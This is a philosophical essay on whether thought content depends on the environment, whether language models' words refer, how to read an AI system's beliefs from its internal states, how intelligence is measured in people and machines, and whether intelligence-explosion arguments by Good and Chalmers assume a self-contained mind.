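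Egan seems right about the mechanism. But Marr also wanted to explain why this mechanism is a way of seeing, and he could not do that without mentioning surfaces and light. A strict methodological solipsist could keep Marr's equations but not his account of why they work. Burge later defended his view of perception in a long book, and the dispute over Marr remains unresolved.

### A content that twins share

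Many philosophers accepted that ordinary content is wide but thought psychology also needs another kind. Fodor gave the best-known argument for this in his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*. He argued that thoughts cause behaviour by virtue of their content, and that whatever causes behaviour must belong to a thing's causal powers. Exact duplicates have the same causal powers but can differ in ordinary content, so some other content, which they share, must cause their behaviour.

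The comparison of an astronaut's strength on the Moon with someone else's on Earth supports the claim about duplicates, and so does the fact that causes act locally. The liquid in a distant lake can move Oscar's arm only by first affecting his nerves. Burge replied that causes can act locally even when scientists classify them by their relations to other things. Fodor admitted that being a planet depends on a relation to a star and still affects what a body will collide with. He therefore needed to explain why wide content is not like being a planet. In 1991 he argued that a relation has no causal role in its supposed effect if logic alone connects the two. Oscar's thoughts about water lead him to look for water, while his double's thoughts about XYZ lead him to look for XYZ. On his view, this difference follows from how we describe the two men, so it is not a discovery about causes.

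What would the shared content be? In 1987 Fodor identified it with a function, in the mathematical sense of a rule that takes an input and gives an output. The input is a context, chiefly the surroundings in which a person acquired a concept, and the output is an ordinary content. Let N be the narrow content that Oscar and his double share when each thinks "water is wet". Then:

N(Earth) = that H2O is wet

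N(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

If a spaceship took Oscar to Twin Earth, his "water" thoughts would at first still be about H2O, because he learned about water on Earth. After many years there, they might gradually come to be about XYZ without his noticing any change.

This proposal is clearly defined, but it has drawbacks. Nobody can say in English what N is, because the contents of English sentences are wide. N also seems to be neither true nor false by itself. If both men think "Lake Superior is full of water", and the lake is full of XYZ, then the double's thought is true and Oscar's is false, although their narrow content is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way round this difficulty. Suppose Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks that it contains water. Each row of the table is a situation he might be in, and the columns show whether the thought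 he has in that situation would be true of various liquids.

| Oscar's situation | XYZ in beaker | H2O in beaker | Sulphuric acid in beaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned "water" among XYZ; beaker holds XYZ | **True** | False | False |
| Learned "water" among H2O; beaker holds H2O | False | **True** | False |
| Learned "water" among H2O; beaker holds acid | False | **True**, but not his case | **False** |

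Each row gives an ordinary content. The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows whether Oscar's thought is true in the situation where he has it: true, true, false. He does not know which row he is in, but he does know that he is right if the beaker holds the same stuff as the lakes and taps he grew up with, and the diagonal captures this knowledge.

The philosophers Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker found a problem with this solution. To draw up the rows, one must decide which situations contain the same thought. If having the same symbol in Oscar's head is enough, the rows include a world where that symbol means that dogs have fur. If the thought must have the same ordinary content, the rows leave out Twin Earth. If it must have the same narrow content, one must already know the narrow content that the method was supposed to identify.

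In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor gave up the idea that psychology needs narrow content and held that its laws could mention ordinary, wide content. Fodor argued that Twin Earth is no threat to such laws, because there is no XYZ. He treated Oedipus, whose case had once seemed to show that reference could not explain behaviour, as an unlucky exception. People usually find out the facts that matter to their plans, such as whether two names belong to one person, and if they did not, their actions would rarely succeed. Fodor also suggested that someone who cannot recognise an elm can use a botanist to identify one, much as one might use an instrument. He kept the formality condition but no longer thought that it obliged psychologists to leave the world out of their explanations.

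Other philosophers continue to defend narrow content, partly because it helps to explain how reasonable people can contradict themselves. In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre grows up in France believing that "Londres" is pretty, then moves to an ugly part of London and concludes that London is not pretty, without realising that the two are the same city. In terms of ordinary content he contradicts himself, yet he has made no error of logic. Defenders of narrow content can say that Pierre's two ways of thinking about the city differ.

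In a 2018 book, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued that no narrow content can play that role. They imagined a man whose brain has two exactly mirrored halves and who thinks "Kit is human" in both at once. One thought is about a person to his left, and the other is about a wax figure to his right. The thoughts match in every internal respect, so they should have the same narrow content, but one is true and the other is false. Hattiangadi replied that the halves might count as two thinkers. David Chalmers replied that content could depend on which particular thought has it and still be fixed by what is inside the person.

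The claim that ordinary content is often wide has broad support, and most of the current disagreement is over whether there is also a useful kind of narrow content. Egan was already calling externalism the received view about meaning in 1991. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer, who has argued against narrow content, told the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now," though this overstates the agreement among philosophers.

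### Do a language model's words refer?

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text. If it learns from text alone, it has never seen an elm, so one might conclude that its word "elm" refers to nothing. According to Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave an influential version of this argument in 2020. They held that meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate, and that a system given only form has no access to that relation.

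In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) used Putnam and Kripke to answer arguments of this kind. They imagined ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The ants have said nothing. But suppose Luke, a student who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Peano, texts the same words. He has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved this, so he must have referred to Peano. Luke has never met Peano and knows only trivialities about him. He can refer to Peano because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano.

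A language model gets its words in a similar way, from text whose history of use connects "Peano" with Peano, whether or not the model can trace that history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that lack of contact with the world is no special obstacle to reference, which depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense. They leave open whether it does.

The question is hard because the founders of externalism did not think that passing on a word was enough for reference. The book *Making AI Intelligible*, by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, applies Kripke's theory to AI and quotes his condition that someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, points out that Putnam also required such intentions. Mandelkern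 and Linzen reply that the intention can be undemanding, since small children use names successfully without thinking about reference. They think it unsettled whether a model can have even this kind of intention. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), deny that models belong to our speech community but argue that a model's words refer anyway, because its output depends causally on its data having been intelligible.

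Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) base their argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* on speakers' intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", believing that she sees a flying mammal, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her statement is still false, because she meant the animal. If a speaker's intentions determine which meaning her words have, and a model has no intentions, then nothing determines what its words mean. Deferring to other speakers can determine meaning only in special cases, such as when Sita repeats an overheard remark without knowing which sort of bat the speaker meant.

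The example shows that intentions can settle what an ambiguous word means, but it is less clear that every use of every word needs a fresh intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that it does, because any string of sounds could belong to many possible languages, and only the speaker's intention determines which one she is using. An opponent might agree that people's intentions created the conventions of English, but hold that a system trained on English text can produce English sentences without choosing to use English. Both positions are consistent with externalism. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the familiar dismissal of models as "stochastic parrots", which recombine words without meaning, depends on an externalist idea of meaning. Someone who thinks that a word's meaning consists in its role in inference has less reason to accept that dismissal.

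Rhee summarises a middle position held by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière, who think that a model's internal states can refer if they carry information about things in the world and training selected them for carrying it. Neither condition requires eyes or hands. Rhee adds that reference is seldom a single link between a word and a thing. A competent speaker can also tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and return to the same topic later. Rhee credits models with at most a derivative form of reference, inherited from the people who wrote the text they were trained on.

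### Reading a machine's beliefs

Externalism also matters in practice to researchers who want to discover what an AI system believes by examining its internal workings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that they aim for a "thought log", a running record of the system's goals, judgements and degrees of confidence. A log for a chess program could record the goal of winning, 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Chalmers argues that identifying concepts is not enough, because a system with active concepts of killing and humans might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to.

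He reviews some early progress. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and trained a second, simple program to read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to turn a black piece on one square white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence than a correlation, since the network was evidently using the information. Attempts to edit a language model's "belief" about where the Eiffel Tower is have been less convincing. After an edit that placed the tower in Rome, a model would advise people to fly there to see it, but it did not complete a sentence about a tower in Rome with "the Eiffel Tower".

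If externalism is true, no log based only on a system's internal states can record its ordinary beliefs, because those depend partly on its surroundings. Chalmers suggests adding facts about the surroundings to the evidence, recording only narrow content, or mixing the two. He thinks an engineer will often lose little by writing "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Philosophers object that "liquid" may have wide content too. This hardly matters for predicting what the system will do next, but it matters more for judging whether the system's beliefs are true.

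The 2026 review of anthropomorphism also warns that models with different designs may arrange their internal representations in similar patterns even though they respond to different properties of their inputs, so a pattern that researchers can decode may not stand for what they think it does. Researchers also disagree about whether these systems have beliefs at all. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that several leading theories of belief imply that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, do have them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which concerns how to get AI systems to report what they know, notes that no theory of belief is universally accepted and that applying the word to machines remains controversial. Chalmers would let researchers avoid the dispute by speaking of goals and representations in a sense loose enough to cover a thermostat.

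### Equal twins

The Othello network also helps to show that, under externalism, two systems can represent different things without differing in what they can do. Suppose engineers on Twin Earth train an identical network on an identical list of moves, but their list records how farmers plant cabbages in a square field. The two networks end up with the same internal connections. An externalist can say that one represents pieces on a board and the other represents cabbages, even though they run the same computations and predict the next item on the list equally well.

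The same is true of Oscar and his double. Neither is cleverer than the other, and if both became a thousand times better at reasoning in exactly the same way, their thoughts would still be about different liquids. Externalism about content therefore implies no upper limit on ability. An argument from externalism to such a limit needs the further premise that a system cannot become much better at solving problems without getting something from its surroundings that it cannot produce by its own computation, and that the surroundings supply this only slowly or in limited amounts.

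Part of this premise is easy to defend. In 1750 Oscar could not have discovered the composition of water just by thinking. His double, reasoning in exactly the same way, would have reached the same answer, and at least one of them would have been wrong. Someone had to do experiments, which Putnam supposed would take the scientists of both planets about fifty years. But an internalist can agree that chemistry needs evidence, and the example doesn't show that a much better reasoner would have needed fifty years to gather it. Alf needed other people to correct him, but a dictionary could have corrected him as well as a doctor, and a machine can store every dictionary. The Twin Earth example can't show whether the world and other people limit how fast ability can grow, because that question is about how thinkers acquire and use their abilities, and Putnam made the twins equally able from the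 start.

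## Where does the idea of intelligence as one agent's stock of abilities come from?

Oscar and his double are equally able because they are copies of each other. Comparing people who are not copies requires a measure of ability, which psychologists began to develop in the early twentieth century. Computer scientists have since adapted the psychologists' work to machines, and some have tried to replace it with a mathematical definition that would fit any agent.

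### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. At one preparatory school, the correlation between marks in classics and marks in French was 0.83, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rise and fall exactly together. Even the ability to tell musical notes apart correlated with marks in classics. Psychologists have since found this pattern in almost every large set of mental tests, so someone who beats the average on vocabulary will probably also beat it on arithmetic and shape puzzles.

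Spearman proposed that every test draws on one general factor, which he called *g*, plus something peculiar to that test:

score = (loading × *g*) + specific part

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on *g*. If scores on all the tests have the same average and spread, and the specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, if vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and pitch 0.4, then vocabulary correlates at 0.56 with arithmetic and at 0.32 with pitch. Spearman could therefore roughly reproduce a table of correlations from one number for each test. Statisticians call methods of this kind factor analysis.

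Real tables fit the equation imperfectly, because similar tests correlate more strongly than *g* alone predicts. Raymond Cattell therefore distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. His student John Horn added further broad abilities, such as visual and auditory processing. In 1993 John Carroll, who had reanalysed more than 460 data sets, proposed a hierarchy with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a few broad ones in the middle and *g* at the top. Psychologists later merged these schemes into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from the two models behind the theory, including smell and touch. A psychologist can accept the broad abilities without believing in a single general factor above them,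 as Horn did.

### A pattern across people

Spearman inferred *g*, the general factor, from correlations between test scores. These correlations describe how people differ from one another, not how much of some substance each person has. If everyone's score on every test doubled, the correlations would not change. In a town of identical people, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor, however intelligent they were. IQ scores are also comparative. Test designers set the average at 100 and adjust the spread to fit the population, so a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much of anything as a person with an IQ of 70.

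The correlations also do not prove that *g* causes people's scores. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the objection that factor analysis cannot rule out other causes of the same pattern. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, suggested that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of processes. If the mind had ten unrelated processes and every test drew equally on six of them, any two tests would share at least two processes, because six plus six is two more than ten. Their correlation would therefore be at least two sixths, or 0.33. All the tests would correlate, even if no single process were common to all of them.

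A psychologist can concede this and still use *g* as shorthand for the fact that test scores correlate. That does not answer an older complaint, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also report, that psychologists can validate intelligence tests only by appealing to intelligence tests. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is "what the tests test".

The complaint has some force against using the tests to define intelligence, but less against using them as predictors, because scores do correlate with school grades and job performance. In a 2015 review of data on more than 100,000 pupils, Roth and colleagues estimated the correlation between intelligence and school grades at 0.54. For performance at work, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated 0.51 in 1998, but Paul Sackett and colleagues got 0.31 in 2022 using more cautious statistical corrections. At a correlation of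 0.31, scores account for about a tenth of the variation in workers' performance. That can help an employer who hires hundreds of people, but it is little use for predicting how any one of them will do.

### A score for every possible agent

Differences among people offer no obvious way to compare a person with a computer. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to both, and started from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They define an agent as anything that chooses its next action based on what it has observed so far, whether it is a program or a person pressing buttons. An environment responds to each action with a new observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and gets a reward if it is right. If the coins are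 fair, the best policy is always to guess one. If they are heavily biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

The agent's universal intelligence is a sum over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter cap this total at 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

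Legg and Hutter had to weight some environments more than others, because there are infinitely many. They favoured simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but examiners mark that answer wrong.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores low on this measure because it could only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well would score higher. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) describes the score as a number between zero and one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, has the highest score. No computer can calculate K exactly either, so the measure is a definition rather than a usable test, though *An Approximation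 of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) proposes a way to estimate it.

### Who chooses the weights?

The choice of weights can decide which of two agents counts as more intelligent. Suppose there are only two environments:

| Agent | Reward in first environment | Reward in second environment | Score with weights 2/3 and 1/3 | Score with weights 1/3 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.67** | 0.43 |
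| B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 | **0.67** |

Neither agent changes between the last two columns. A leads when the first environment has more than 6/11 of the weight, and B leads when it has less.

Legg and Hutter give nearly all the weight to simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the few that do not. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) raises a similar worry and suggests that a very intelligent being might sometimes do worse than a less intelligent one.

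What counts as simple also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter measure the length of programs for a particular universal Turing machine, one that can imitate any other. Switching to a different machine changes K by at most the length of a translation program, but even a 50-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a quadrillion.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the choice of weights can distort the measure. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the left-hand button, the weights can be chosen to fall mostly on an environment that behaves normally while the agent keeps to the policy but gives no further reward once it presses anything else. An agent like AIXI that took these weights as its starting beliefs would keep pressing the left-hand button unless it expected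 almost no reward for doing so, and so would never learn that the other buttons were safe. Leike and Hutter proved that, with suitable choices of machine, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, and AIXI arbitrarily close to the minimum. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

One could object that nobody would choose such a contrived machine. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if everyone used simple machines. It is hard, though, to say which machines are simple. One could accept only machines that some standard machine can imitate with a short program, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that choosing the standard machine then raises the same problem.

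An agent that does better than another in every environment comes out ahead whatever the weights are, but the size of its lead depends on the scale. Hutter points out that a chess program's score I, running from 0 to 1, could equally well be written as 1/(1 − I), which has no upper limit. A program that improves from 0.5 to 0.75 raises its score by 50% on the original scale but doubles it on the new one, from 2 to 4. Both scales rank programs in the same order, so the ranking does not determine which scale measures the "real" amount of intelligence.

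### Testing machines on human abilities

Another approach goes back to the human tests. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and speed. Of two OpenAI models that have since been replaced, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

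The equal weights are again a choice. GPT-5 would score 74 per cent if general knowledge, literacy and mathematics shared 60 per cent of the total, but 47 per cent if working memory, memory storage, memory retrieval and speed shared that 60 per cent instead. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile. They say the weakest component limits overall intelligence, as it limits an engine's horsepower. By that comparison, a sum is the wrong calculation, because an engine with one broken part may not run at all, even if the other nine are excellent.

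Human tests also may not mean the same thing when a machine takes them. A person who does well on an IQ test has almost certainly not trained on a separate method for each kind of question, but a computer might contain only such methods. Legg and Hutter raised this objection to earlier work in 2007, noting that such a machine could get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues guard against this by specifying kinds of task rather than a fixed list of questions, and by recommending that examiners rephrase questions a model may have seen. These precautions help, but the correlations behind the ten abilities came from studies of people, and the abilities may not group together in the same way in a machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for identifying exactly whom it compares machines with, but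 finds it unclear whether a machine qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, published a different scheme in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. It proposes giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile that doesn't require an overall score.

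The two schemes differ most over tools. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it a "capability contortion" when a model searches the internet for facts it cannot reliably recall, because the search hides a weakness in its memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since developers often do not disclose how a product works and its parts may be hard to separate. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model's intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. They also acknowledge that a system with a search engine can pass a history test without remembering any history. They say that, at a minimum, the people it is compared with should have the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but it no longer measures what the system or the people could do without tools.

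### Agents and their surroundings

Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that it is a mistake to ask what an agent could do entirely by itself. They define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks, much as fragility is a disposition to break, and ask what has that disposition. Suppose a battery, a wire and a socket are connected so that any bulb screwed into the socket lights up. No one or two of these parts can light a bulb, so the disposition belongs to the whole circuit. Barack and Jaegle think that people and their surroundings form similar wholes. A man with Alzheimer's disease may still reach a museum in Manhattan, because the regular grid of streets lets him find it by trial and error. In a forest, having lost his phone, he cannot get back to his car. They conclude that the ability to find the way belongs to the man and Manhattan together rather than to him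 alone.

Barack and Jaegle raise an objection to their own view that they call "profound", which is that a plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but nobody thinks the carbon dioxide is part of the plant. They answer by leaving out whatever a person needs for every kind of task, such as air, and including what matters only for some tasks, such as a street grid for finding one's way. This rule works for air, but it would seem to leave out language too, because people use language in nearly everything they do. Yet Barack and Jaegle name language as part of the context that makes people intelligent. They do say that the rule will not settle every case.

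They also deny that agents from different contexts can be compared on a common scale. They imagine Fred, a Stone Age craftsman who has spent years learning to make the best axes of his time, and George, who makes far better tools in the year 3000 by pressing buttons. George would beat Fred on a modern intelligence test but lose to him on a test of Stone Age skills. Imagining that both grew up in George's world may not make the comparison fairer, because Fred succeeded partly through his ability to submit to a master for many gruelling years, and that trait might do him no good in a city run by robots. By the same reasoning, *g* measures only how well people do on tests in classroom-like settings, and "general" AI makes no sense until someone says which tasks and contexts it has to cover.

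Barack and Jaegle support their view of *g* with reviews that find it has little predictive power outside academic testing. Even the lower estimate for job performance, 0.31, counts against the strongest version of this claim, because it means that something that helps people on tests also helps them at work. Part of this may be a fit with demands that tests and jobs share, such as reading instructions and tolerating boredom. But a person who does well in many different settings does seem to have an advantage that isn't specific to any one of them.

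Barack and Jaegle allow people to rank agents by fixing the tasks, the contexts and the weights, so they disagree with Legg and Hutter only about whether any such choice deserves to be called "general". They consider a system that outperforms the smartest human at every task people now do, and reply that the technology needed to build it would also change what people could do, so a fair comparison would let people use that technology too. This is reasonable if the question is what humanity could achieve, but less helpful to someone who wants to know what the system could do without human help.

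Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish the question of who or what is intelligent from the question of how to test it. An employer who watches a candidate negotiate with other people and then gives her an individual mark treats intelligence as hers but tests it in a group. One could also treat a firm as intelligent, and psychologists have looked for a general factor in groups' test scores. Most AI benchmarks test one model on its own and attribute the result to that model, so they are individual in both respects. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest that some AI systems have done unexpected harm because developers tested them without considering the social setting in which people would use them.

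They also argue that "intelligent" is partly a term of praise, like "healthy", so anyone who defines it has to decide which abilities are worth having. Leaving out physical tasks, for example, treats mental work as more important. They want the people whom AI will affect to have a say in such decisions. A defender of testing can agree and still point out that doctors measure blood pressure well, although health is something people value. Once people have decided which tasks matter, how well a system performs them is a question of fact. The argument does show that no list of tasks is neutral, although the single AGI score can easily look neutral.

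### What a solipsist can say about ability

None of these measures came from methodological solipsism. Spearman published decades before psychologists modelled the mind as a computer, and Legg and Hutter's approach is almost the reverse of Fodor's. Fodor left the world out of his account of the mind, whereas Legg and Hutter wrote that they do not care how an agent works, provided it performs well in many environments. A strict methodological solipsist could not calculate their score, because the reward depends on how the agent's actions affect the world.

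Methodological solipsism does not imply a single scale of intelligence either. A list of the symbols in a person's head and the rules for operating on them might explain everything she writes in an examination, but someone would still have to add a standard of success to decide how many marks she should get.

But a solipsist can give a good account of what the agent contributes. Just as Fodor treated narrow content as a rule from contexts to ordinary contents, one can describe ability as a rule that takes a context and gives a level of performance. For the man looking for the museum or his car, with invented numbers:

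P(Manhattan) = 0.6

P(forest) = 0.1

An exact duplicate of the man would share the whole rule, even if he had never left the forest. In this sense the ability is the man's own, just as a glass is fragile even while it sits safely in a cupboard. Barack and Jaegle's examples do not show otherwise. But reducing the rule to a single number means choosing which contexts to count and how to weight them, and nothing inside the man determines that choice.

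The solipsist and the examiner work in similar ways, which may be why their views so often go together. Both study one person at a time and try to exclude the influence of that person's surroundings. An examiner reasonably confiscates phones and forbids talking so that she can compare what the candidates can do without help. But she cannot tell from the results how much of what they achieve on an ordinary working day depends on their phones and friends.

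## Which arguments for superintelligence assume a self-contained mind?

I. J. Good set out the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He compared machines with individual people, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine would design better ones than people can. This would start the explosion, and people would never need to invent anything again. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, and he thought its builders would need to understand the brain or human thought better. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since other machines would design them.

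A critic might object that Good treats a mind as a sealed box. That could mean any of four assumptions:

- Intelligence is a single quantity, which one can compare between any two systems.
- It lies inside the system that has it.
- It stays the same when the system moves to a new setting.
- A system with enough of it can design a better system.

Good's argument does not need intelligence to be a single quantity, because a machine that beats every person at every intellectual activity comes out ahead however one weights the activities. He also did not think of ability as one thing. In a remark included in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he says that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people in imagination.

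However, a machine that outperforms every individual may not outperform a group. It could outdo each engineer in a chip company and still design worse chips than the company does. Good could add that people would run many copies of the machine, and that the copies would work together at least as well as the engineers. This is plausible, but it is an extra premise about groups.

Good's argument does need some form of the last assumption on the list. He classed design as an intellectual activity, so his argument requires better thinking to produce better designs, at least when the designer has whatever else the job takes.

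### From AI to AI++

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with separate premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where it went wrong. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He argued as follows:

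- AI will exist before long.
- If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon afterwards.
- If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon afterwards.
- Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon afterwards" means within decades. Every step is also conditional on there being no defeaters, which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision to stop building such systems.

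For the first premise, Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation, a computer simulation detailed enough to behave roughly as the original brain does. He argued that if the brain is a machine, as the other organs seem to be, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the result will be AI. He measured intelligence by behaviour to avoid a dispute over whether an emulation would understand anything. He also argued that if evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to do it much faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), his reply to 26 commentaries, he gave this second argument a smaller role because the evolution of intelligence might require extraordinary luck. Anyone able to ask the question would find that it had happened on their own planet, however unlikely it was.

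The emulation part of the argument comes closest to assuming that intelligence can move to a new setting unchanged. A perfect emulation of an engineer would have her dispositions, just as an exact duplicate of the man who gets lost in forests would perform as he does in any given context. But it would not have her workshop, colleagues or hands, so its achievements would depend on what its owners supplied instead. Chalmers accepts this. When Francis Heylighen objected that human intelligence depends on having a body, Chalmers answered that developers could simulate the body and its surroundings too, and he allowed an extra century for the work.

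The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but people cannot easily improve it to produce more intelligent children. Emulation has a similar problem, because making a copy of a brain more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original. Engineers can usually improve programs, learning algorithms and artificial evolution. Chalmers thought that even a non-extendible method such as emulation would help people to find an extendible one.

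Good's reasoning supports the last step. Chalmers starts with the first AI+ that is more intelligent than its creator and calls the difference in intelligence δ. Each later generation must then exceed its creator by at least δ. Without this minimum, the gains could continue forever but add up to little. Drew McDermott raised this objection, and Chalmers replied that the definition of δ already excludes such a series. It remains an open question whether each generation can produce another that is better by δ.

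Chalmers's argument relies on a proportionality thesis: any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase, 49 generations are enough. But if a 10 per cent gain allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

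Chalmers thought that diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replied that Alan Turing's design capacities were only a little greater than an average person's, yet the difference was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designs nothing important. The example leaves out Turing's reliance on other logicians, whose work he built on, and on engineers, who made the hardware. It still suggests that a modest difference between two people in similar surroundings can have enormous effects. It doesn't show that such differences would keep producing large gains for 49 generations, and in 2012 Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators had examined the thesis.

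A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences tested the argument with a parody. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a "superteacher", who teaches better than any existing teacher, could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" should follow. Nothing like this has happened. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. An AI designer can avoid the second limit by building a different kind of system, but the parody still shows that being very good at something is not always enough to produce someone better at it.

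### An explosion without a measure

Chalmers admitted that this version assumes that intelligence exists and that one can compare it between systems. For readers who doubt this, he gave another version that needs only two particular capacities, G and H. G has to amplify itself, meaning that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Programming ability is a plausible candidate. H is something people care about, such as skill at a certain kind of reasoning, and a large enough increase in G must always bring some increase in H.

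Let G(x) be how good x is at programming, and let G′(x) be the programming ability of the best programmer that x could create. The argument is then:

- We can create a system, AI₁, that programs better than we do. Say that it is δ times as good, where δ is greater than 1.
- G′ rises at least in proportion to G. So the best programmer that AI₁ could create is at least δ times as good as the best that we could create.
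- AI₁ is itself one of the systems that we could create. So AI₁ can create an AI₂ that is at least δ times as good as AI₁.
- By the same reasoning, G(AIₙ) is at least δⁿ × G(us).

If δ is 2, the seventh generation programs more than a hundred times as well as we do. We can make this claim without saying how intelligent that generation is, but we have to argue separately for each capacity we care about. Chalmers, for example, doubted that happiness goes along with design ability, though he thought it more likely that a good designer could create happy systems.

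This version still needs a scale for G, and rescaling changes the size of the gains, as it did for Hutter's chess program. Scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16 rise by 100 per cent at each step, but on a logarithmic scale they become 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100 per cent to 50 to 33. Chalmers acknowledged that if the argument works for one measure, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled one, so he restricted it to measures that match people's intuitive judgements. It may be more useful to look at H. If H is the number of open problems a system can solve in a week, rescaling G does not change whether the tenth generation solves more of them than the first.

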